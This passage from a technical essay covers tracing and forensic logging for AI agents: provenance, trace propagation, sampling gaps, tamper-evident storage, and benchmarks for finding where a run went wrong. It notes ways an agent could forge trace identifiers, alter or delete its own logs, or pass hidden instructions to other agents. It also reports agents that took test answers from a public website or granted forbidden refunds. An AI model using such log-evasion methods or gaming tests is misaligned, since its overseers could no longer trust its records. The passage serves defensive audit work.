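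Recording a derivation is harder than recording a parent. W3C warns that an activity may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first, and gives the example of paint that an artist mixes but never puts on the canvas. The problem is much worse with a language model, because each call uses everything in the input, perhaps hundreds of messages, and the record doesn't show which of them affected the output. If the wrong price appears only in the email, that is good evidence that the output derived from the email. Otherwise the investigator may have to rerun the call with and without the email.

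Even a correct derivation link doesn't show that the source justified the result. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. They separate influence links from support links, and treat a path along which content flowed as only a candidate for support until someone checks it.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts W3C's PROV model to language model agents. It adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code and wraps the model in another piece of code. Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, then records and connects the inputs and outputs.

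One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors send data to a physics simulation, another program scores the possible settings for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. The choice becomes part of the input for the next layer, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print.

If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can follow the graph back to the prompt and response, the scores, the simulation and finally the sensor data. They can also follow it forward to find later decisions that used that choice. A span tree would usually list these steps in order, but the engineer would have to work out which data went into which step.

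Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, and they report no figures for speed or accuracy. The added line of code records only a function's inputs and outputs. If the function also deletes a file and its output doesn't show this, the graph won't include the deletion. PROV-AGENT organizes the record well, but it still needs effect fields or kernel records to supply the missing changes.

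### Simultaneous actions and data volume

An operator who controls the tool can avoid most of the guesswork in AgentSight and ExecWeave. When the shell tool starts a command, it can save the process identifier, start time and host on the tool span. The start time is needed because Linux reuses process identifiers. An investigator can then find the same process in the kernel's record and follow its children, even if two agents ran `npm test` at the same moment. A process in a container may have a different identifier from the one the host uses, so the tool should save the container's identifier too.

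A filter that keeps only events from the agent's descendant processes doesn't work when the agent hands its task to a process that was already running. For example, an agent may send code to an open Python session or use Docker's background service to start a container. The filter would probably discard the resulting events because the tool didn't start either process, so the operator has to record those services separately.

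The amount of data also limits how much an operator can keep. ExecWeave's longest workload left 12.4 MiB of files after 6.7 seconds. At that rate an hour would produce

$$\frac{12.4}{6.7} \times 3{,}600 \approx 6{,}700 \text{ MiB}$$

or about 6.5 GiB. A real agent would normally produce less because it spends time waiting. ExecWeave reduces the clutter in its graph by combining repeated events, so that seventeen opens of one file become a single link with a count of 17.

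A reasonable compromise is to record every process start, write, deletion and outgoing connection, but to keep only a count of most reads. Reads from folders with passwords or customer data should be recorded individually, because a single one can be a security incident.

### When the effect is on someone else's server

Kernel records cover only what happens on the local machine. Wong and Chen note that local evidence about a remote tool can establish the call and the network connection, but not what the tool did internally. If an agent asks a payment company for a refund, the operator can record the request and the reply, but not whether any money moved.

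After the call, the harness can query the service for the payment's status and save the result. This is better than trusting the first reply, particularly after a timeout, but it shows only the status at that moment. If the status has changed, another user or program may have changed it, rather than the tool call.

If the service keeps an audit log, it is usually the best evidence of what a tool call changed. The log can show that the request arrived, which account sent it and which record changed, and the agent normally can't edit it. Matching its entries to the trace is easy if the harness saved the request identifier that the service returned. An investigator who has only timestamps faces the same ambiguity as ExecWeave, and the two clocks may also differ.

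Audit logs also have gaps. Some record changes but not reads, so they may not help after a data leak. The service decides how long to keep entries and which customers can see them. If several agents share an account, an operator can't tell from the log which one acted. An entry can also omit the effect that matters. For example, an email service may log that it accepted a message but not whether anybody received it. Before relying on an audit log, an operator should have the agent read one test record and change another, then check whether both actions appear.

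The two records are most useful when they differ. If the trace has one refund and the payment company's log has two, the library that sent the request may have retried it without reporting the retry to the harness. If the log has a refund that no trace contains, either the tracing missed a call or someone else has the agent's key.

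## Linking the pieces and preventing gaps

To compare a trace with another system's log, an investigator must be able to match their entries, and both records must be intact. Programs can make matching easy by passing a shared identifier with each request. The records are less certain to be intact, because a recording system may discard a run's record to save money, lose part of it in a crash, or store a version that the agent has altered.

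### The traceparent header

Engineers call the passing of identifiers context propagation. The usual format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), which defines a header for web requests called `traceparent`:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

Hyphens separate its four fields:

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The edition of the format |
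| Trace ID | `0af7…319c` | The trace that the request belongs to |
| Parent ID | `b7ad…3331` | The caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this trace |

Suppose the harness of a refund agent calls an order service, which in turn calls a payment service. The link forms like this:

1. The harness starts a span with the identifier `b7ad6b7169203331` and sends the header above.
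2. The order service keeps the trace ID, starts a span of its own with the new identifier `00f067aa0ba902b7`, and records the harness's span as its parent.
3. The order service sends the payment service the same trace ID, with `00f067aa0ba902b7` as the parent ID.

Each program exports its own spans, and the backend uses the identifiers to assemble the tree.

If the header is missing or unreadable, the receiving service starts a new trace without raising an error, which leaves two traces that each look complete. A good way to find these breaks is to look for root spans in a service that only agents call, since every span there should have a parent.

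The header is also easy to forge. An agent that can run shell commands can send a request with any trace ID, and so place its activity in another agent's trace. W3C warns that malicious callers could create colliding trace IDs that make monitoring data unusable. An investigator should use the credential to establish who sent a request, and the trace ID only to find the entry.

### Where the link breaks

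A header works well when one program calls another over the web and waits for the reply. Agents often do other things:

| Boundary | Why the link breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | A worker picks up the job later, with no incoming request to read a header from | Store `traceparent` with the job |
| Subprocess | The new program can't read the harness's memory, which holds the current span | Pass the value in an environment variable, which the program then has to read |
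| Resumed session | The harness has restarted and the earlier trace has ended | Save the last trace and span identifiers with the session |
| Outside service | The service ignores the header, starts a new trace for privacy, or keeps its spans to itself | Save the request identifier that the service returns |

The repair for subprocesses doesn't help with ordinary commands such as `git` and `rm`, because they don't create spans. For those commands, the process identifier on the tool span is still the best link.

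A gateway can't repair these breaks either. As Wang points out, it records only the traffic that passes through it, so local tools and planning need instrumentation in the harness.

### Subagents and conversations

When a main agent starts a subagent in the same process, the harness already has access to the current span, so the subagent's spans usually appear in the right place. A subagent on another server needs the header to link its spans to the main agent's. OpenTelemetry recommends the span kind `CLIENT` for agents that run in another process and allows `INTERNAL` for those in the same one. The span kind helps explain why an agent span has no children. If it is `CLIENT`, the likely cause is a broken link or a service that doesn't share its spans, and if it is `INTERNAL`, the instrumentation probably failed to record the agent's steps.

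OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.agent.id` doesn't reliably separate one subagent from another. Its example value looks like the identifier of an OpenAI assistant, which is a saved definition that many runs can share. If a main agent starts five copies of one research agent, all five may have the same agent identifier. The harness should therefore give each run an identifier of its own:

```
agent definition   researcher, version 12
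agent run          run-3307
started by         run-3301, tool call call_19
task text          4c8e
result text        a90b
```

The last two values are hashes. They let an investigator find the exact assignment in the main agent's record, and the point where the subagent's answer entered the main agent's input.

The conversation identifier joins traces more loosely. It can group the ten traces from a session of ten prompts, but it doesn't show which trace depended on which. Grouping by it also leaves out a subagent's traces if the subagent has its own conversation identifier.

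### Span links

A span can have only one parent. For other connections, OpenTelemetry has span links, and a span can have many of them. Each link points to another span in the same trace or a different one. It contains that span's trace and span identifiers and can have attributes.

When a worker takes 20 refund requests from a queue and checks them together, it can start a new trace with a link to each request's span. Choosing one request as the parent would be arbitrary and would hide the connection to the other 19. A resumed session can also start a new trace, with a link to the last span of the old one.

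Links point backward in time, because the earlier span has normally ended before the later one starts. This makes it easy to trace a wrong refund to the request behind it, but finding everything that used a malicious request requires a search for all links to that request's span. Some backends may not support this search, so operators should try it before they need it.

### Tool calls through the Model Context Protocol

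Agents reach many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which often can't use a web header. A local MCP server may exchange messages with the harness through its input and output streams, which have no headers. Over the web, one connection can carry several tool calls, each of which needs its own parent. MCP therefore puts the trace context inside each message, in a field called `_meta`:

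```
id       42
method   tools/call
tool     query-orders
_meta    traceparent = 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* gives an example of the tree that results when both sides cooperate:

```
invoke_agent support-router
├── chat gpt-4o
├── tools/call query-orders         recorded by the MCP client
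│   └── tools/call query-orders     recorded by the MCP server
└── chat gpt-4o
```

Without the context, the server's span starts a separate trace. Protocol instrumentation can also create duplicate tool spans. To avoid this, the conventions specify that MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to the existing span if other instrumentation is already recording the tool's execution.

The names in `_meta` have to match exactly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) normally expects a prefix on such names, but makes an exception for trace context. According to the accepted MCP proposal, a library that used `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead of `traceparent` would break traces. In *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, Cole proposes using `_meta` in the Agent Client Protocol too, so that a client program can pass its trace to the agent it starts.

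Support for trace context varies considerably between MCP packages and versions. Kludex (2026) describes a change to the Python package that creates client and server spans, but nothing records them until the user configures OpenTelemetry. The Ruby package only delivers the trace context values, and developers have to connect them to a tracing library themselves (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*). Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, had to patch private parts of version 1 of the Python package to link servers running in the same process, while version 2 propagates the context itself. A single test call will show whether the server's span has the client's span as its parent.

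### What the July 2026 revision changes

MCP's July 28, 2026 revision removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Servers could previously group calls into a session, and investigators could search for those calls by session identifier. OpenTelemetry's attribute for this identifier is `mcp.session.id`. A saved search that uses it will probably find nothing from programs that have moved to the new revision.

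Servers that need to keep state between calls now issue a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends this because the model can see the handle and use it across tools. But OpenTelemetry's default spans leave out tool arguments, so they lack the value that connects the calls. An operator can record the handle in a separate attribute, or record a keyed hash instead if the handle gives access to anything.

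The revision also makes repeated requests harder to interpret. If a connection breaks during a call, the client has to send the call again under a new request identifier, even though the server may already have carried out the first one. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server replies with `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Two `tools/call` spans for one refund could therefore mean that the customer was refunded twice, or only that the user confirmed the refund. To distinguish these cases, the harness should put its own tool call identifier on both spans, along with an attempt number and the reason for the repeat.

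### Why a parent is not a cause

A parent span doesn't show which earlier step influenced an operation, and that step may be in a different trace. Suppose an agent reads a forged email on Monday and saves a note with a fraudulent bank account for a supplier. On Thursday, another agent finds the note and pays $9,000 to that account. Thursday's trace is complete, with a payment span under an agent span, but the cause of the loss is in Monday's trace. Without a link between the two traces, an investigator would know that the agent had trusted a note but not where the note came from.

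The program that stores the note can save its origin with it:

```
memory entry     supplier-204, version 3
text             8d2e
written by       trace 7c1f, span 02ab, Monday 10:14
sources          email 55c0
replaces         version 2, text b716
```

The program that retrieves the note then records the use:

```
memory entry     supplier-204, version 3
text             8d2e
read by          trace e390, span 91d4, Thursday 15:40
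link             trace 7c1f, span 02ab   relation: memory read
entered input    model call 6
```

The record needs the version because somebody may correct the note on Friday. The hash shows that the agent received the text written on Monday, and the last line shows the first model call that could have used it. If the payment came from an earlier call, such as call 5, the note couldn't have caused it.

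The same fields work for messages between agents, shared files and stored search results. If a program merges several notes into a summary, the summary needs a link to each note. These fields show only that the information was available to the agent, not that the agent acted on it.

All of this depends on the information passing through software that records it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages through a package store, which no one had instrumented as a message channel. An agent can also leave instructions in a code comment, a file name or a public web page. If another agent reads them, its recorded input will contain the text but no link to the agent that wrote it. An investigator can search for distinctive phrases that appear in both transcripts, but this will miss anything the first agent paraphrased or encoded. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two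 runs were independent.

### Choosing runs at the start

Many systems keep only some traces. A program can decide at random whether to trace a run when it begins. This keeps overhead low because the program never creates or sends spans for the runs it skips. With a 10 percent sample, though, a given incident has a 90 percent chance of going unrecorded.

The loss is worse if a run produces several traces and the programs choose separately. For a run with four traces, the chance of keeping all of them is

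$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or once in 10,000 runs. The chance of keeping at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

so about a third of the runs would leave some evidence, nearly all of it incomplete.

Programs can avoid keeping only fragments of a run by applying the same sampling rule. Each program hashes the run's identifier, reads the result as a number, and keeps the trace if the number falls in the lowest tenth of the possible range. All four traces are then kept together in 10 percent of runs, but nine in ten incidents are still missing. W3C notes that random trace IDs can serve the same purpose, but that works only within one trace, so a run with four traces needs an identifier that all four share.

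If the harness decides not to record a run, the `sampled` flag in `traceparent` can lead remote tools to skip recording it too, because W3C recommends that services respect the caller's choice. Tools that move money or delete data should therefore keep an audit log regardless of the flag.

A program that decides at the start whether to keep a trace also knows very little about the run. For spans that create an agent, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that instrumentation should set at the start because they can affect sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these can show whether the agent will later make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder.

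### Choosing runs after they end

A collector can instead hold a run's spans until the run ends, then decide whether to keep them. The usual rules keep runs that contain an error or took unusually long, which suits engineers looking for faults. But an investigator is often interested in a run where every call succeeded. When the agent cancelled all 14 of a customer's orders, its query was fast and returned a success code, so these rules would discard the run.

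Long agent runs are also a problem because a collector can't hold spans in memory forever. After a fixed wait, it decides whether to keep the trace. If the wait is 30 seconds and the run takes two hours, it decides before most of the run has happened.

Retention rules work better when they are based on what the agent did. An operator can keep every run that includes a payment, a deletion, an outgoing message, a refused permission or a change to the agent's instructions. These rules require tools with clear names. If a coding agent does everything through the shell, the rule would have to examine the commands, and no one is likely to list every way to delete a folder.

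Keeping every run makes more sense for agents that can cause serious harm. At 4.2 MB each, the size of the earlier 200-step run with hashes, a thousand runs a day would take about 1.5 TB a year. Complaints often arrive long after a run, so an operator who can't store that much could keep every run for a few months and only a sample after that. Even three months might have been barely enough for Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

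Whatever the rule, the operator should keep a short entry for every run, including discarded ones, with its identifier, start and end times, manifest hash and, if it was discarded, the reason. Otherwise an investigator can't distinguish a discarded run from one that never happened.

### Spans that never arrive

Instrumentation normally exports a span only when the operation ends, because the span needs an end time. If the operating system kills the process, every open span is lost, along with finished spans still waiting in memory. In an agent run, the enclosing `invoke_agent` span is most at risk because it may stay open for hours. If it is lost, its exported child spans have a parent identifier that matches no span in the trace.

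A crash also tends to destroy the evidence of its cause. If an agent runs a command that fills the disk or kills the harness, that command's span is still open when the crash happens, so the trace contains all the harmless earlier steps but omits the command that caused the crash.

The harness can prevent this by writing a start event before it runs a tool, with the tool's name, its call identifier and a hash of the arguments. The arguments go to the content store. For dangerous tools, the harness should wait until the collector confirms it has stored the event. If each confirmation takes 20 milliseconds, a run with 200 such calls takes four seconds longer. The operator also has to decide what the agent may do when the collector is down. It usually makes sense to let it keep reading files without a record, but not to let it send money.

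Overloaded queues drop spans without any crash. Suppose 50 agents share a process, each producing one span a second, and the queue holds 2,048 spans. If the backend is unavailable for ten minutes, the queue fills in about 41 seconds. The process then loses roughly 28,000 spans while the agents carry on as usual. OpenTelemetry's data format can record how many attributes, events or links a program removed from a span, but those counts are stored in the span itself, so they are lost if the span never arrives.

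Three additions make such gaps visible. A sequence number counts the records from each writer, such as a harness process. A heartbeat is a short record that the writer sends at regular intervals. A dropped-record count shows how many records the writer knows it has lost. Here is the end of one run with a heartbeat every 30 seconds:

```
no.   time       record
118   14:02:09   start: shell tool, call_77, arguments 3fd0
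119   14:02:30   heartbeat, dropped so far: 0
121   14:03:00   heartbeat, dropped so far: 1
```

Record 120 is missing, and the last heartbeat confirms that the harness dropped it. The missing record may have been the end of `call_77`, so the investigator can't tell whether the command finished. There is no heartbeat at 14:03:30, which suggests the process stopped or lost its connection in the preceding half minute.

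The writer must assign each record's number before any queue or sampling rule can discard the record. Each restart needs a new writer identifier, because a counter that goes back to 1 could look like tampering. When a run ends normally, a final record should give the total number of records, because a missing last record leaves no gap in the numbers.

### Clocks that disagree

Clocks on different computers rarely agree exactly. If the server's clock is slow, its span can appear to start before the client sent the request. An investigator who sorts all records by timestamp might then conclude that a payment came before its approval.

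When one span encloses another across a network, the four times are enough to estimate the difference. Suppose the harness sends a request at $t_0 = 10.0$ seconds and receives the reply at $t_3 = 12.0$, by its own clock. By the server's clock, the server's span runs from $t_1 = 7.1$ to $t_2 = 8.9$. The estimated difference is

$$\frac{(t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_3)}{2} = \frac{-2.9 - 3.1}{2} = -3.0$$

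so the server's clock is about three seconds behind. The exchange took 2.0 seconds and the server accounts for 1.8 of them, which leaves 0.2 seconds for travel and for any work outside the server's span. The estimate can therefore be wrong by at most 0.1 seconds in either direction, provided neither clock jumped during the call. The investigator can add three seconds to the server's other entries from around the same time.

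Clocks sometimes jump, for example when a laptop wakes up and corrects its time. Sequence numbers still give the order of one writer's records, and the collector can add the time it received each record. Between machines, messages are the safest evidence of order, because a server can't answer a request before the client sends it.

### Storage that the agent can't change

An agent with access to the computer where its harness runs may be able to edit the session file, change the settings that turn on logging, or delete records before the exporter sends them. It might do this without a harmful goal, for example by deleting its own logs when told to free up disk space.

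If the collector accepts data from any program on the machine, the agent can also send it invented spans. It is best to run the agent's commands in a sandbox that can't reach the harness, its files or the collector. The harness runs outside the sandbox and promptly sends each record to another machine.

That machine should use append-only storage, which accepts new records but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. The account that writes the records should not have permission to move that date earlier. The people who run the agent should not administer the storage, because an agent that stole one of their credentials would then gain control of the storage. Append-only storage can't stop an agent from sending a million useless records, so the operator also needs a limit on volume and an alert when volume is unusual.

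Privacy law can conflict with a log that nobody can erase. One solution is to encrypt the text with a different key for each customer, store it outside the log, and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the log. Destroying a customer's key then makes that customer's text unreadable and leaves the log intact.

### Hash chains

Append-only storage depends on trusting whoever runs it. A hash chain gives other people a way to check. Each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

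$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is record number $n$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. The chain begins with an agreed value, $h_0$. Three records from a refund might look like this:

```
r1   start refund_order, order 1182        h1 = 9a41
r2   approved by staff member 88, $180     h2 = 03fe
r3   refund completed, $180                h3 = c7d8
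```

Suppose someone changes the approved amount in `r2` to $80. Recalculating the second hash no longer gives `03fe`, so the check fails. If they also replace `h2` with the new hash, `h3` no longer matches. Removing a record from the middle, inserting one or changing the order causes the same kind of mismatch.

But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change and produce a consistent chain. Deleting the last few records also leaves a valid, shorter chain. To detect either, a checker needs a copy of a recent hash stored where the attacker can't reach it. If the harness sends the latest hash to an independent server every minute, an attacker can rewrite, at most, the records added since the last copy without being detected.

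A secret key can narrow this window further. The harness adds a keyed hash to each record, derives the next key from the current one, and erases the old key. An agent that breaks into the harness gets only the current key, so it can forge later records but not earlier ones. The checker needs the original key, which must stay on another machine.

Redacting a record that is already in the hash chain breaks the chain, so the operator should redact records before adding them. If a sampling rule later discards records, the operator has to keep their hashes. When several agents write at once, keeping one chain for each writer is simpler than forcing all their records into one order.

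If the collector builds the hash chain, the chain covers only the records that reach the collector, so a span lost on the way leaves no break. Building the chain in the harness can expose that loss, but the harness runs closer to the agent.

In either case, the chain protects a record only once it has been added. If a compromised tool reports that it listed a folder when it actually deleted it, the chain preserves the false report. If the harness never records a tool call, the hashes are still valid and the sequence numbers still consecutive, so only a record from another system, such as the kernel or the payment company, can reveal the missing call.

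## Testing whether a trace is enough

An operator can test a record by giving it to someone who didn't see the run and asking what happened. Researchers have tried this on several collections of failed runs, mostly with language models as the readers. The models usually do badly, sometimes because the record lacks the evidence and sometimes because they overlook it.

### Locating a fault and explaining a failure

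In most of the experiments, the reader has to name the step where a run went wrong. This is easier than an investigator's job, because the reader already knows the run failed and the answer is always one of the recorded steps. In a real incident, the cause may lie outside the run, for example in a setting that somebody changed a week earlier. Several causes may also have done harm only in combination.

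The step that caused a failure can be debatable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, except when a later component is supposed to catch the mistake. If one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a checking agent lets it through at step 6, the correct answer is step 6, although a developer would probably want to fix both. The experts who labeled the paper's runs often disagreed at first, with agreement scores of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

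### Who&When and TRAIL

Who&When is a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested on it three ways of having a language model find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method found the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, finds the right step in 46.0% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from hand-built ones. Without this search, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 18.9%. Some failures may have no single right answer, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that a newer collection, Who&When Pro, accepts more than one for some runs.

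*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, which is to find and classify every error in a trace. It uses 148 OpenTelemetry traces from agents that searched the web or fixed bugs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in these traces, including reasoning errors (such as inventing a tool's output), planning errors (such as repeating the same call) and system errors (such as exceeding a service's rate limit). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the type and the location right.

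That score is weak evidence about serious failures, because many of the marked errors are small. In one, the agent printed the first 20 characters of a folder listing instead of the first 20 entries. Deshpande and colleagues also added restrictions to some of the agents' instructions to provoke more errors, so the mix of errors may differ from ordinary use. Newer models might do much better than those from early 2025.

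### A rule that reads nothing

Some high scores may have little to do with reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on their collection of failed customer service runs.

The rule works because of how the runs were labeled. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so no step had made failure inevitable. By convention, the label in these cases goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the rule did about as well as chance.

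They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. By that measure, the methods they tested gain nothing on runs where the agent gave up, but several published methods still clearly beat the best rule on other collections. Accuracy also depends heavily on the collection. The method in *ReCast* (2026) finds the right step in 84% of runs in one collection and 27% of runs from one system in another.

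Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether a monitor could tell which runs had failed. A language model that read the transcripts called 99% of them failures. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one. A monitor that used the agent model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about 79% of the time, versus 55% for a monitor that compared the text. Ordinary traces don't contain activations, and customers of hosted models usually can't record them.

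### Faults that researchers planted

Labels are more reliable when researchers cause the fault themselves. *When Agentic Executions Fail* planted ten types of fault in the tools, model calls, safety checks and messages of five multi-agent applications, then removed every sign of the planting from the traces. The study produced 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones, and five language models had to name the type of fault and the component it affected.

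The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault type first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the faulty component in 31% and got both right in 22%. The other four models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do.

The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool returned an error, every model listed the right fault among its top three in at least 23 of 25 runs. When the planted fault made a safety check approve a request that it should have blocked, no model did so in more than one of 25 runs. The false approval looked exactly like a real one, so a reader would need the policy that the check was supposed to enforce in order to recognize it.

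The researchers then gave three of the small models a normal run of the same task for comparison. The largest model's recognition rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized tool responses and by 35 for slow tools. The comparison didn't help with the false approvals, because the safety check had also approved the request in the normal run.

More text didn't help either. A typical full trace had about 108,000 tokens, so the researchers also made a short version with one line per span. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored slightly better on the short version, at 24.8% against 21.6%, and reading all 275 short traces cost $1.91, compared with $16.45 for the full ones. But when the researchers ran the model again, nearly half of its first choices changed.

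*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes llmmas-otel, a tool that plants faults in an existing system and records normal and faulty runs in the same format. The experiment measured delay and did not ask anyone to find the fault. In ChatDev, a system of cooperating coding agents, a one-second delay in one model call made the run 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 14 seconds, so a few runs account for much of the average. Runs of the same task vary in length even without a fault, so some of the extra time may be unrelated to the planted delay.

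### Removing fields on purpose

The most useful experiments for someone choosing what to record are those that remove fields and measure the effect. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with everything each component received and produced. A language model could search the record and had to find the responsible component and the decisive step:

| Record | Right component | Right step |
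|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task, agent configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each component's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without either, so outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because outputs alone don't show what information a component had when it acted. Who&When contains only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases. Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy by only three percentage points, to 33%. In these experiments, the model was also given the correct result of the task. Without it, the score for the complete record fell to 26%.

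Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The model found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run and only 8% of those in the first third. Early steps include many of the planning mistakes that later steps depend on.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) uses one kind of planted fault. In each run, agents and tools have to update a record, such as a support ticket, and a registry translates short names into records. In a faulty run, one component chooses a valid short name that belongs to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component looks up the name, and the update succeeds on the wrong record. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to find which component chose the name, and at which step.

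Given the complete record, the models found the step where the fault originated in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields they could map to OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still recognized nearly every faulty run, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of those runs. About 99% of their answers instead named the update where the damage became visible. Zhu and Pu chose these fields themselves, so real OpenTelemetry instrumentation may record more or less.

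They also removed one group of fields at a time:

| Fields removed | Runs where the model found the origin |
|---|---|
| None | 40–100% |
| The component's choice of name | 0% |
| The registry and the documents behind the choice | 9–66% |
| Tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81–100% |

The score of zero is partly due to the study's design. Zhu and Pu planted each fault in two places, and the two records become identical once the choice is removed. A reader that always gives the same answer to the same record can therefore be right at most half the time. The models scored zero instead of 50% because they nearly always blamed the later step, which looked up the name.

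Tool arguments still matter, despite the result in the last row. The test records store the choice of name in a separate field. In most real agents, that choice is in the tool arguments or the model's output, and an operator who leaves these out loses it.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that a record is insufficient. They used pairs of identical records with different origins, so the correct answer was that the record did not establish the origin. Claude Opus 5 named an origin anyway in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to first rule out other explanations reduced these errors for the first three models and made no difference for the other two. It also increased how often GPT-5.6 Sol declined to name an origin when the record was sufficient, from 24% to 34% of such cases.

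A reader may have the evidence and still not use it. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), adding information about possible causes improved final accuracy less than it improved the chance that the evidence included the true cause.

Which fields matter also depends on the question being investigated. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) is about linking sessions in which one attacker used several agents. In its main collection, hiding tool arguments hardly affected the results, because the method relied on the order of the tool calls. In smaller tests with two agent frameworks, hiding the prompts hurt linking more than randomly dropping tool events did.

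### Reading the logs behind a score

All these experiments except the monitoring tests start with a visible failure or a planted one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should read the logs even when a score looks normal, because a pass or fail can conceal three kinds of problem:

- The score may not reflect the agent's ability. Some agents found a test's answers on a public website, and others failed because their environment lacked a software package.
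- The ability may not carry over to ordinary use. About half of the code changes that passed one popular test would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.
- The agent may have done something dangerous on the way. A syntax error and the deletion of an entire code branch can both count as one failed task.

Their own case is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They examined logs from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight, the database or the grading was wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5, a common score for this test that estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

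The increase is less surprising than it looks. The two averages imply a score on the 25 faulty tasks of

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%$$

and removing half the tasks nearly doubles an average if almost every agent fails them. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and their instructions to the model that read the logs told it to skip successful runs. They could therefore find errors that made the scores too low but were unlikely to find any that made them too high. Still, half the tasks were defective, and nobody could have learned that from the scores. Naagarajan and Streif built their collection partly on the same airline tasks, so some of their failures may be mistakes in the answer key.

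The second result concerns agents that give in to pressure. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated airline customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis, including that better tests would make it unnecessary and that only results matter. They reply to the first that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They reply to the second that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave later, and that a success reached by luck or by dangerous means is a poor basis for that prediction.

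The third and most serious objection is that logs are so long that language models have to read most of them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behavior is much easier than carrying out the whole task. In their check, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. That is accurate enough to choose which logs a person should read first, but not to replace the person. Even two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks.

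*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding what the analysis is for before starting. Someone looking for cases where an agent deleted a database can tolerate many false alarms, since each is quick to check, but must not miss a real case. Someone estimating how often agents cheat needs to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. An engineer tells a maintenance agent: "Delete the stale test records. Leave production alone."

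1. The agent spends 40 model calls working out which records are stale. The harness then compacts the conversation into a summary that keeps the first instruction and drops the second.
2. The main agent puts a task in a queue: "Delete stale test records through cleanup-db." A subagent on another server picks it up. The queue doesn't store a trace header, so the subagent's spans form a separate trace. Two other maintenance runs queue the same sentence that afternoon.
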